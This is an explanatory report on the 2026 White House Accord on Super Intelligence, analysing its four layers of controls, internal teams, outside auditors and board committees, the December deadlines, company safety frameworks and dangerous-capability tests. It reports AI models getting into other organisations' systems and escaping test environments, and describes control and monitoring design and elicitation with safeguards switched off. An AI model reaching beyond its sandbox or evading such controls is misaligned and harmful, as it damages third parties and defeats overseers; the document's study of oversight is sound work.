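# The four layers of controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

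## What was signed on 29 September 2026, and why

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a one-page voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company committed to four layers of checks on its most capable models: controls on the models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord has no legal force, and Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, two days after the signing, that it came without penalties or a timeline.

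The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the accord concerns models that the companies already build and sell. Elsewhere, the word typically means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On the day of the signing, Trump also issued a separate executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", in which he told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Existing legal definitions stay as they are for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In early December some agencies were still writing "AI", Giella found,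 although Trump had called people who do not use his term "the enemy".

### Models, controls and checks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and newer models soon overtake it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was a frontier model in September 2026. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting it until it performs well. The developer then deploys it, which means putting it to use for customers or its own staff.

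A company decides separately whether to train a model and whether to deploy it, and it can stop at either point. OpenAI stopped at deployment the day before the signing, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press report on the meeting, *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (The News International, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

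A control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects unwanted behaviour or use of a model. For example, engineers can configure a network so that a model under test cannot connect to the internet.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, staff might set up a practice computer network, tell the model to break in, and record how far it gets. An audit checks whether a company does what it claims to do. If a company claims that someone reviews every security alarm within a day, an auditor would draw fifty alarms from the logs and look for a review of each one. Good results on an evaluation don't guarantee good results on an audit, or the reverse. Under the accord's third layer, a company may bring in either an auditor or an evaluator, so it has considerable choice over what the outsider examines.

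Either company staff or outsiders can do both jobs. Staff know the model best and can look at it every day, but they work for the executives whose product they may be holding up. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff had detected the danger, so that part of the internal check worked, but the people with the power to act on the warnings did not act. An outside assessor is harder to overrule, but usually sees only what the company chooses to show, and the company may be paying the assessor.

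For these reasons, few people propose relying on one kind of check. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, proposes rigorous evaluation by the developer, assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most serious risks. Outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. The accord's four layers cover the first two checks but not government testing.

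### The summer of 2026

Federal policy on frontier models was voluntary well before September. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to new models 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to end confusion about how it planned to regulate such models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies left with a new voluntary framework, and that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the rules stayed private.

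With 30 days of early access, a government tester may discover before a model is released that it would teach users to build a weapon. Early access does much less about a model that causes trouble while the developer is still testing it. That problem emerged over the summer, when companies disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments and into other people's systems. One incident involved Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models and data. By early August, OpenAI had published details of how autonomous agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software as a person would) had coordinated during that incident, and Nolan was already reporting further hacks by AI agents. Basu calls the series the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

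The incidents intensified a dispute over whether to slow frontier development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the most prominent advocate of slowing down. Altman was by now talking about pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had distanced his company from the calls for a slowdown. Even the companies that were worried faced commercial pressure not to slow down. According to Basu's summary, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

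On the morning of the meeting, before the executives arrived, Trump said at the launch of a government chatbot that "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. Rugaber and colleagues report that his reason was competition with China. He sees a race with a winner, a loser and no second place, and he thinks the United States is ahead. He also played down the two governments' agreement, made the week before, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. At home, he was worried about local opposition to data centres, which was growing in both parties. He said the executives had agreed to soften it by giving money to schools or reducing energy costs.

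A limit on training or a binding federal rule was therefore unlikely to come out of the lunch. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) predicted as much that morning in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, writing that the administration wanted to stay out of the way and let the industry set its own guardrails, while others were calling more and more loudly for the government to step in. Both camps could agree to controls and audits. Their public positions suggest that Amodei could sign because outsiders would get to look inside the companies, and that Zuckerberg could sign because nobody had to slow down. Neither has explained the decision in those terms, but this reading fits what they said afterwards.

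### Who wrote it, and who was in the room

The text came from one of the companies it binds. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea arose in a conversation Zuckerberg had at the White House state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at that dinner. He then talked to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the next meeting with Trump, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests.

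This account relies on unnamed sources. Stan counts three for the report in Gold's outlet, Semafor (one original source and two who confirmed it), and five for a later report in Politico, which described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Some of these people may have spoken to both outlets. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, the two outlets agree on the main point, and Politico's sources add that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. The accord was an industry draft with government edits, and the people who wrote its audit terms run companies that will be audited under them.

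Trump and Johnson hosted the lunch in the East Room. The guest list had 31 names on it, among them Vice President JD Vance, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Six executives signed for their companies:

- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI
- Elon Musk for xAI
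- Jensen Huang for Nvidia

Brockman signed for OpenAI because Altman was in San Francisco for the company's annual conference. Musk's company appears as both xAI and SpaceX in accounts of the accord, and he heads both. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists it as xAI, the developer of the Grok model, as does Basu. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) identifies Musk with SpaceX. The White House also named SpaceX when officials met the six companies again in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump signed too, and posted the page on Truth Social, his social network, late on the evening of 29 September.

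Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, as Stan's headline reported, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both came to the lunch. Their absence from the list of six signatories is weak evidence that either company refused, because the heads of AMD, Broadcom, Micron and ServiceNow had accepted the same invitation and their companies did not sign either. The accord may have been meant for developers of frontier models, with Nvidia added because Huang had helped with the draft, but that would not explain why Microsoft and Amazon are missing, since both train models of their own. Dislike of outside scrutiny looks like a poor explanation in Microsoft's case. By December the company was asking for a legal requirement that the government test the most advanced models before release, a much stronger measure than the accord.

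Apple was missing altogether. It had received no invitation, according to 汤 (2026), in *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法*, an account of the lunch for Chinese readers.

### First reactions

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He also said, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Courts enforce a constitution, whereas a company that breaks a moral promise mainly risks its reputation. His other remarks fit "morally binding" better. He said that he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves. But he also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement.

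David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI and used to be the White House's AI czar, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and credited Trump's leadership. Basu read this as declaring the job finished.

Amodei's endorsement of the accord was fairly cool. He had just signed a page about how to address the technology's risks, but he called it only "a start". He told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

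Zuckerberg used almost the same phrase. Outside the White House, he said "this is a start" and described an accord "that the whole industry could come to". He was more specific than the others about the contents, telling reporters that the boards of all the companies would independently review what the auditors reported. Despite the shared wording, he and Amodei had wanted different things. Amodei had been asking for slower development and did not get it. Zuckerberg had wanted a text that everyone would sign, and by that measure the start had already gone well.

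One of the warmer responses from outside the companies came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might have been expected to welcome self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the framework in many ways a positive step, but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The page's reference to future "laws or regulations", which Basu calls vague, leaves the signatories or Congress some room to answer those questions later and keeps a tougher federal regime possible.

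## What the text commits each company to, and by when

The accord has one page of text and a second page for the signatures. The signatories start with a statement of responsibility, describe the four layers, promise to keep meeting about standards and finish with a line about later laws. Because the text is so short, its meaning depends heavily on single words, especially the verbs.

### "We believe" and "should"

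The signatories open by saying they believe "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" while earning the trust of customers and the public, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

This sentence states a belief about who is responsible, but it doesn't commit anyone to any action. A company that released an unsafe model would have acted badly by that standard, but it would not have broken a promise made here. The responsibility also covers only a company's "own technology", so Google takes on no duty for what Meta's models do. Trump signed the page too, but this sentence assigns no duties to the government.

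The next sentence introduces the four layers, and reports differ on its verb. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish them. The Free Press Journal uses "must" and "mandates", which are its reporter's words. "Should" fits better with an agreement that both the White House and the companies treat as voluntary. With that verb, the layers describe how a responsible developer behaves, much like a professional body's code of conduct.

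The subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and in the closing line, as Mascellino reports it, the companies commit to the measures whether or not they become law. A company that skipped a layer would therefore be breaking its word, even though the sentence describing that layer reads like advice.

The Free Press Journal also reports a line about robust processes for resolving issues "promptly", which was the closest the September text came to a deadline.

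### The four layers, verb by verb

**Controls.** Each company is to implement "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". Capabilities are what a model can do, and alignment is how far it does what its developers intend, including following instructions and respecting limits. The monitoring covers training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" leaves the list open, so a company may add other dangers, but it has committed only to monitoring the three named.

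Monitoring a model's capabilities only requires a company to watch them. If a company tests a model, finds that it would greatly help someone make a nerve agent, records the result and releases the model anyway, it has still monitored the model's capabilities, though it may have broken the spirit of the opening sentence.

The signatories use a much stronger verb in their firmest promise, which is to "ensure" that none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is a promise about results, so a single incident would count against it. Mascellino connects the wording to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed over the summer. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

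Read literally, the promise is probably too strong to keep, since no engineer can guarantee that a capable model will never find a way out. It is also ambiguous. The phrase "in unintended ways" almost certainly applies to both verbs. If it applied only to "access", the companies would have promised that their models will never hack at all, which would rule out using them to test a customer's defences with the customer's permission. An auditor would also have to decide whose intention counts before testing anything, because when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the user intended the break-in and the developer did not.

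**The internal team.** Each company is to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that any problems get fixed. A company that gave its team no authority over engineers or release dates would fall short of this wording, because the team couldn't get problems fixed. The text doesn't specify how much authority is enough.

Each company is to "partner with" an independent **external auditor or evaluator**, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. "Partner with" is loose enough to cover both a paid contract for a yearly audit and a two-week research collaboration on one model. The text sets no minimum length or level of access, and it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor. The outsider is responsible only for the assessment, and getting problems fixed is left to others.

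Each company is to designate an independent committee of its board. This committee must "oversee and receive reports from" both the auditors and the staff who run the controls, and see that problems get fixed. Designating a committee doesn't require creating a new one or appointing new directors, so a company could add AI safety to the duties of the committee that already reviews its accounts.

### Who reports to whom

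A hypothetical incident shows how the parts should work together. During a hacking exercise on a practice network, a model finds a route to the open internet and begins probing a stranger's server. A monitoring program raises an alarm, and the engineers who operate the controls cut the connection. The internal team then investigates whether the alarm went off quickly enough, why the route existed and whether anyone has closed it. Some weeks later, the outside auditor tries the same route and a few similar ones to test the repair. The engineers, the internal team and the auditor report to the board committee.

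| Who | Job | Reports to | Must see that problems get fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams operating the controls | Watch the models and keep them out of other systems | Board committee, and in practice the internal team | Not stated |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work | Board committee | Yes |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Board committee | No |
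| Board committee | Oversee the others and receive their reports | Nobody named | Yes |

The internal team has no explicit right to reports from the engineers, but it could hardly check the controls without them.

Sending every report to the directors improves on a system in which warnings reach only the executives, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But the text doesn't provide for the auditor to speak to the directors without executives in the room. Such a provision would improve the design, because a committee can "receive" a report that management has already softened and summarised.

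The four layers do not require a company to share any report outside the company. If Anthropic's auditor discovered that a widely used kind of test environment leaks, they would not require Anthropic to warn OpenAI, the government or anyone else who relies on the same software.

### Meetings about standards, and later laws

Companies might pass on that kind of warning at the meetings they promised to hold. Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They would be setting standards for themselves, and "regularly" could mean every month or every other year. They set no date for a first standard and did not promise to adopt whatever the group agrees on.

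A forum for such meetings already exists. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the government and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of a separate channel for each firm. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the group in 2023. Faisal gives no source for the change, but if he is right, Microsoft could have a say in how the accord works without having signed it.

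The signatories of the 2026 accord close by saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they set no end point for their promises. By contrast, the companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), under the Biden administration, intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the document described the commitments as a step towards a legal regime.

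The companies can't drop the four layers on the ground that Congress is still debating, but they have also given no sign that they want Congress to finish. The 2023 document also differed from the accord in recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their part in building AI. The accord sets the same duties for all six, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and OpenAI mainly sells models.

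### Gaps that affect all four layers

Each layer has weaknesses of its own, but several omissions weaken all of them at once.

The accord does not define "frontier model." It could have used the computing power spent on training, scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or a list of named models, and each method would cover different models. A small model that writes excellent attack code would qualify under an ability test but might not under a computing threshold. Without a definition, each company decides which of its models the accord covers. Nvidia could conclude that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to audit, but the December deadlines name Nvidia along with the other companies, which suggests that neither it nor the White House reads the text that way.

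The text also has no rule for models that a company uses only internally. The controls apply "during training and deployment". If a company finished training a model and let its own engineers use it to write code for six months without selling it, most developers would call that deployment, but the company could still say that it had deployed nothing. This omission is serious because a model can do harm before it has any customers. All the incidents that Mascellino lists came out of testing, so a rule that covered only what customers use would have missed them.

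There is also no common standard. The internal team and the auditor must both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what is intended. Suppose two companies have the same alarm system. One intends to review every alarm within a day and does so for 95% of them. The other intends to review every alarm within a month and always does. An auditor who applied the test strictly would fault the first company and pass the second, although the first is much safer. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, centers his objection on this problem in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

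A detailed technical standard may be premature, because nobody has settled how to measure alignment and a rule written in September 2026 might be useless by the following spring. These are much weaker reasons to omit a few plain minimums, such as a maximum time for reviewing an alarm, which the companies could have agreed on quickly.

The companies don't have to publish anything, including their standards, the auditor's name, the auditor's findings or a count of incidents. This is hard to reconcile with the opening sentence about earning the public's trust. The public could reasonably trust a company more after reading an audit, but it is hard to see why people should trust it more just because an audit exists.

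None of the layers obliges a company to stop training a model or hold back a release when a check fails. The closest requirement is the duty to fix problems, but a company might argue that it can fix a model while customers are using it. There is no penalty for breaking any of the promises.

The September text also had no dates, so until December nobody could say a company was late. The government and the companies have since begun to close this gap, but none of the others.

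### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December 2026, the government's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from a statement the White House posted on X that evening.

| Deadline | Commitment | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
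| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Board committee |

Semafor's report, which broke the news and is quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), counts four goals instead of five, presumably because the roadmap and the standards both concern controls. Semafor says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but still calls the accord nonbinding. Both descriptions are accurate. A company that misses a date faces no legal penalty, but from 1 January any reporter can ask it to name its auditor.

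The wording changed between September and December. "Partner with" became "hire", which is firmer because hiring somebody normally means a contract and a fee. The September text allowed either an auditor or an evaluator, while the December text mentions only an auditor, though the White House may only have been abbreviating. "Empower" became "form", which is weaker because a company can form a team without giving it any power. The December statement adds dates to the accord and doesn't replace it, so "empower" should still apply.

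The outsider's job also changed. In September it was to assess whether the controls work, but The Jerusalem Post reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests a continuing presence, whereas an assessment could be a single visit. It also suggests watching the models themselves rather than checking the company's controls. A company could write either job into the contract and cite a White House document in support.

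The promise about hacking also changed. In September the companies promised to keep their models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but in December the word was "unexpected". After the summer's incidents, a developer might expect a model under test to try to escape, even though the developer doesn't intend it to, and the December wording would not cover such an escape. The change looks like loose drafting rather than a deliberate attempt to weaken the promise, and auditors would do well to use the September word.

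Only the commitment about the board leaves the companies room to fall short. In the passages The Jerusalem Post quotes, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, whereas they "committed" to the internal standards. Faisal applies "will aim" to all the measures, but the quoted wording doesn't support that.

The controls apply to "critical areas", a term in the statement that Faisal says nobody has defined. He and The News International, in *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), both report that the companies must deliver roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, so those are presumably two of the areas. Neither mentions chemical threats, which the September text lists alongside them.

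### The order of the dates

The companies went 65 days, from 29 September to 3 December, without any deadline. They then had 28 days until the first one, or 19 working days not counting Christmas Day, to choose an auditor, agree on what the auditor may see and sign a contract. A company starting from nothing would struggle to do that well. Some of the six probably had an outside auditor in mind before they accepted the date, and any that did not will be tempted to sign a short, vague contract. The second deadline falls 31 days after the first, on a Sunday.

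Oddly, a company must hire its auditor by 31 December but doesn't need any standards for its controls until 31 January. For the first month, the auditor may therefore have no rule for judging, for example, whether staff review alarms quickly enough.

This matters less if the outsider is really an evaluator. Someone who tries to coax a model out of its test network will learn something useful even if the company has no written standard. An auditor can also use January to learn the company's systems and get access to its logs. An auditor who arrives early enough to see a draft standard can point out that it is too vague to test. But if the auditor goes from commenting on the standard to writing it, it will spend the following year auditing its own work. Rules on auditing company accounts restrict this kind of double role for the same reason.

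It would have been more natural to write the standards, build the controls, have the internal team check them and only then hire an auditor. The best defence of the December order is that it is easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, while standards can stay in draft for years. A company that had to finish its standards first would have a good excuse for never hiring one.

The standards will also be "internal", so even after the deadline there will be no common standard, which the September text also lacked. By February there could be six sets of minimum standards, and the company with the lowest would have the easiest audit to pass.

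The board committee is in a similar position to the auditor. It may have to review compliance before the standards exist if it meets in mid-January, or only a day after they appear if it waits until the end of the month. Either way, it is unlikely to have an audit report. At a first meeting, the directors can do little more than confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a document.

### What would show that a company met each date

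The roadmap will be the easiest commitment to check, because the companies have promised to announce it. A page of principles would technically meet the commitment, but a convincing roadmap would name particular controls and give each one a date. For example, it might say, "From 1 March, a named member of staff must approve every route to the internet for a model under test." These dates will matter more than the official ones because, as Faisal points out, the companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

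An announcement that the internal team exists is very weak evidence. AI developers already employ safety staff, and a company could meet the deadline by giving some of them a new team name. Better evidence would be a written mandate and the names of the person in charge and the person they report to. An outsider should check that the mandate lets the team see the logs and make other teams fix what is broken.

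A company can show that it has hired an auditor by naming one, and the evidence is better if the auditor confirms it. The confirmation should include the contract's date and subject. Testing one model before its release is useful, but it does not assess whether the company's controls operate. A statement that the company "works with leading independent experts" would not show that it had hired anyone.

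The minimum standards are harder to check, since a company may keep an internal document to itself. In that case, the most outsiders can hope for is a statement from the auditor or the board committee that a finished version existed on 31 January. A published summary would be much better if it set standards specific enough for a company to fail, such as "We review every alarm within 24 hours" rather than "We review alarms promptly."

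Boards rarely publish their minutes, so the evidence that a committee met will probably be a sentence from the company. That sentence should at least give the date and the directors who attended. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and describe their board committees in yearly filings, which may offer some confirmation later in 2027. If a committee does not meet in time, the company can still truthfully say that it aimed for that date.

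A finished audit would be the most useful evidence, but Stan notes that the text sets no date for completing one. It sets no date for starting one either. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December 2026 and receives its first audit report in 2028 will have met the only deadline that concerns its auditor.

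## First layer: testing models for dangerous capabilities

The accord's first layer starts with monitoring what a model can do, and the companies have more practice at this than at anything else in the accord. Anthropic has published rules for such tests since September 2023. All six signatories have a safety framework, a public document that sets out which dangers the developer tests for and how it will respond. Testers everywhere follow roughly the same order. They describe a harm, set a threshold, choose tests, get the model to perform as well as it can, and repeat the tests as the model improves, after which someone has to act on the results.

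### From a harm to a threshold

"Biosecurity" is too broad to test, so testers need to know who might cause the harm, how bad it would be and what stops those people today. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers two cases for biological and chemical weapons. In one, a model helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In the other, a model helps a team with millions of dollars develop a novel weapon, which the team could otherwise do only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

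For each case, the company sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of dangerous ability at which it says it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold when it can significantly help people with basic training, and the higher one when it can substitute for a specialist they lack.

Neither threshold is a number, so whether a model crosses one depends heavily on what testers compare it with. For the higher threshold, Anthropic compares it with a hypothetical world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each model with its predecessor, each might add only a little danger, and after ten releases the company could have a very dangerous model that had never crossed a threshold.

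OpenAI's top threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The second ability is easier to test, because testers can build one hardened network and see whether the model gets in.

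### Getting the model to do its best

The cheapest tests consist of questions or short tasks. They run quickly but cover one skill at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Testers can't run a complete test like this for biological or chemical weapons because the final steps would be a crime, so they use harmless stand-ins and infer the rest.

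Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers give the model suitable tools, good instructions, and enough time and computing power. They also switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack scores zero on a hacking test even if it could hack well.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are easy to do badly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

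When elicitation is weak, a model's failure on a test is much less informative than a success, because a model that failed to break into a network might have succeeded with a bigger budget. An auditor who reads that a model "did not reach the threshold" should therefore ask how many attempts the model had, how much each attempt could cost and who wrote the instructions.

### When to test, and what a result leads to

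By the time a model is finished, the company has spent the money and wants to sell it, which is a reason to test earlier even though testing only the finished model would be simplest. From October 2024, Anthropic's rule was to run a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements following the main training. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic said the previous limit of three months for later improvements had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

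The July 2026 policy sets deadlines for reports instead. Anthropic promises a Risk Report, an account of its models' dangers and its precautions, every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This second promise covers only risks from misaligned models and from automated research, so a big jump in biological skill in a model that only staff use would not trigger the 30-day deadline. Since the accord calls for monitoring during training as well as deployment, an auditor would need the dates of the tests themselves.

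A test result also has to lead to a decision. The company can filter dangerous answers, restrict the model to vetted users, guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely, or delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the change leaves far fewer test results that would oblige the company to stop.

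The other signatories respond differently. The entries below use the 2025 editions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment and xAI's Risk Management Framework, and those companies may have changed their thresholds since. OpenAI's entry combines its April 2025 Preparedness Framework with the wording on hacking that OpenAI published for Astra.

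| Company and edition | Areas covered | Thresholds | When a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Biological and chemical; no threshold for cyber | Significant help with known weapons; replacing scarce experts on novel ones | Keep current filters, access limits and security; for novel weapons, extend them to more uses |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | All three | High and Critical, for cyber and for biological and chemical together | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
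| Google, September 2025 | All three | Enough help to attackers to add expected harm on a severe scale | Review a written safety case before general release; tighten security |
| Meta, February 2025 | All three | High: significant help towards a catastrophe. Critical: the model would uniquely enable one | High: hold back release. Critical: stop development |
| Nvidia, 2025 | All three | A risk score for each model | Restrict access to the weights; add safeguards |
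| xAI, August 2025 | All three | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Strengthen refusals and filters before deployment |

Anthropic's missing cyber threshold is the most surprising entry, because cybersecurity comes first in the accord's list and Anthropic's own models got into other organisations' systems. The company can still test for hacking ability and discuss it in a Risk Report. But it has not said in advance which result would require a response, so an auditor would have no standard to hold it to.

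xAI's limit measures something else altogether. A model that knows how to do great harm but refuses 96% of the time would pass, and so would a model that knows nothing. The figure is useful for judging safeguards, but the accord asks companies to monitor capabilities, and for that xAI would have to test the model with its refusals removed.

Meta's edition has the toughest response on paper, which is to stop development. One of the outcomes it lists is a fully automated break-in to a company-sized network protected by best practice, and an OpenAI model has now done something close to this in a test. Meta would stop only if its model uniquely enabled a listed outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk, so the company has a lot of room to decide that it may continue.

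### Hacking: the Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the test, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the simulation and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

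Three OpenAI models attempted it, with their cyber safeguards off and no human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one in Constantin's headline, took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fault in the institute's equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

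The institute says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, and the test's design fits the part of the definition about a hardened target and a general goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

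The setup error is the most damaging of these, because getting that first foothold is often a large part of an attack. The institute plans to test break-ins from outside separately in the next version. Even so, taking control of a hardened network from a foothold is hard, and the Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which leaves little doubt that they can do it under these conditions. The institute considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

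Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests the limits of what the model could do. It used real software and hardware and sorted the challenges by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

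What a member of the public can do with the model also depends on how well its safeguards hold, which these figures don't measure. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a determined user can keep trying. OpenAI therefore applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors.

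OpenAI had warned before the launch that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold. It still released the model on 4 September, with the Critical rating and the added safeguards.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices, and two judgements

A cyber range measures what a model can do alone, but the biological thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps people. The most direct way to measure that help is to give a model to some people and withhold it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Most were undergraduates and 84% were novices in biology, so they fairly closely resembled the people described in Anthropic's lower threshold.

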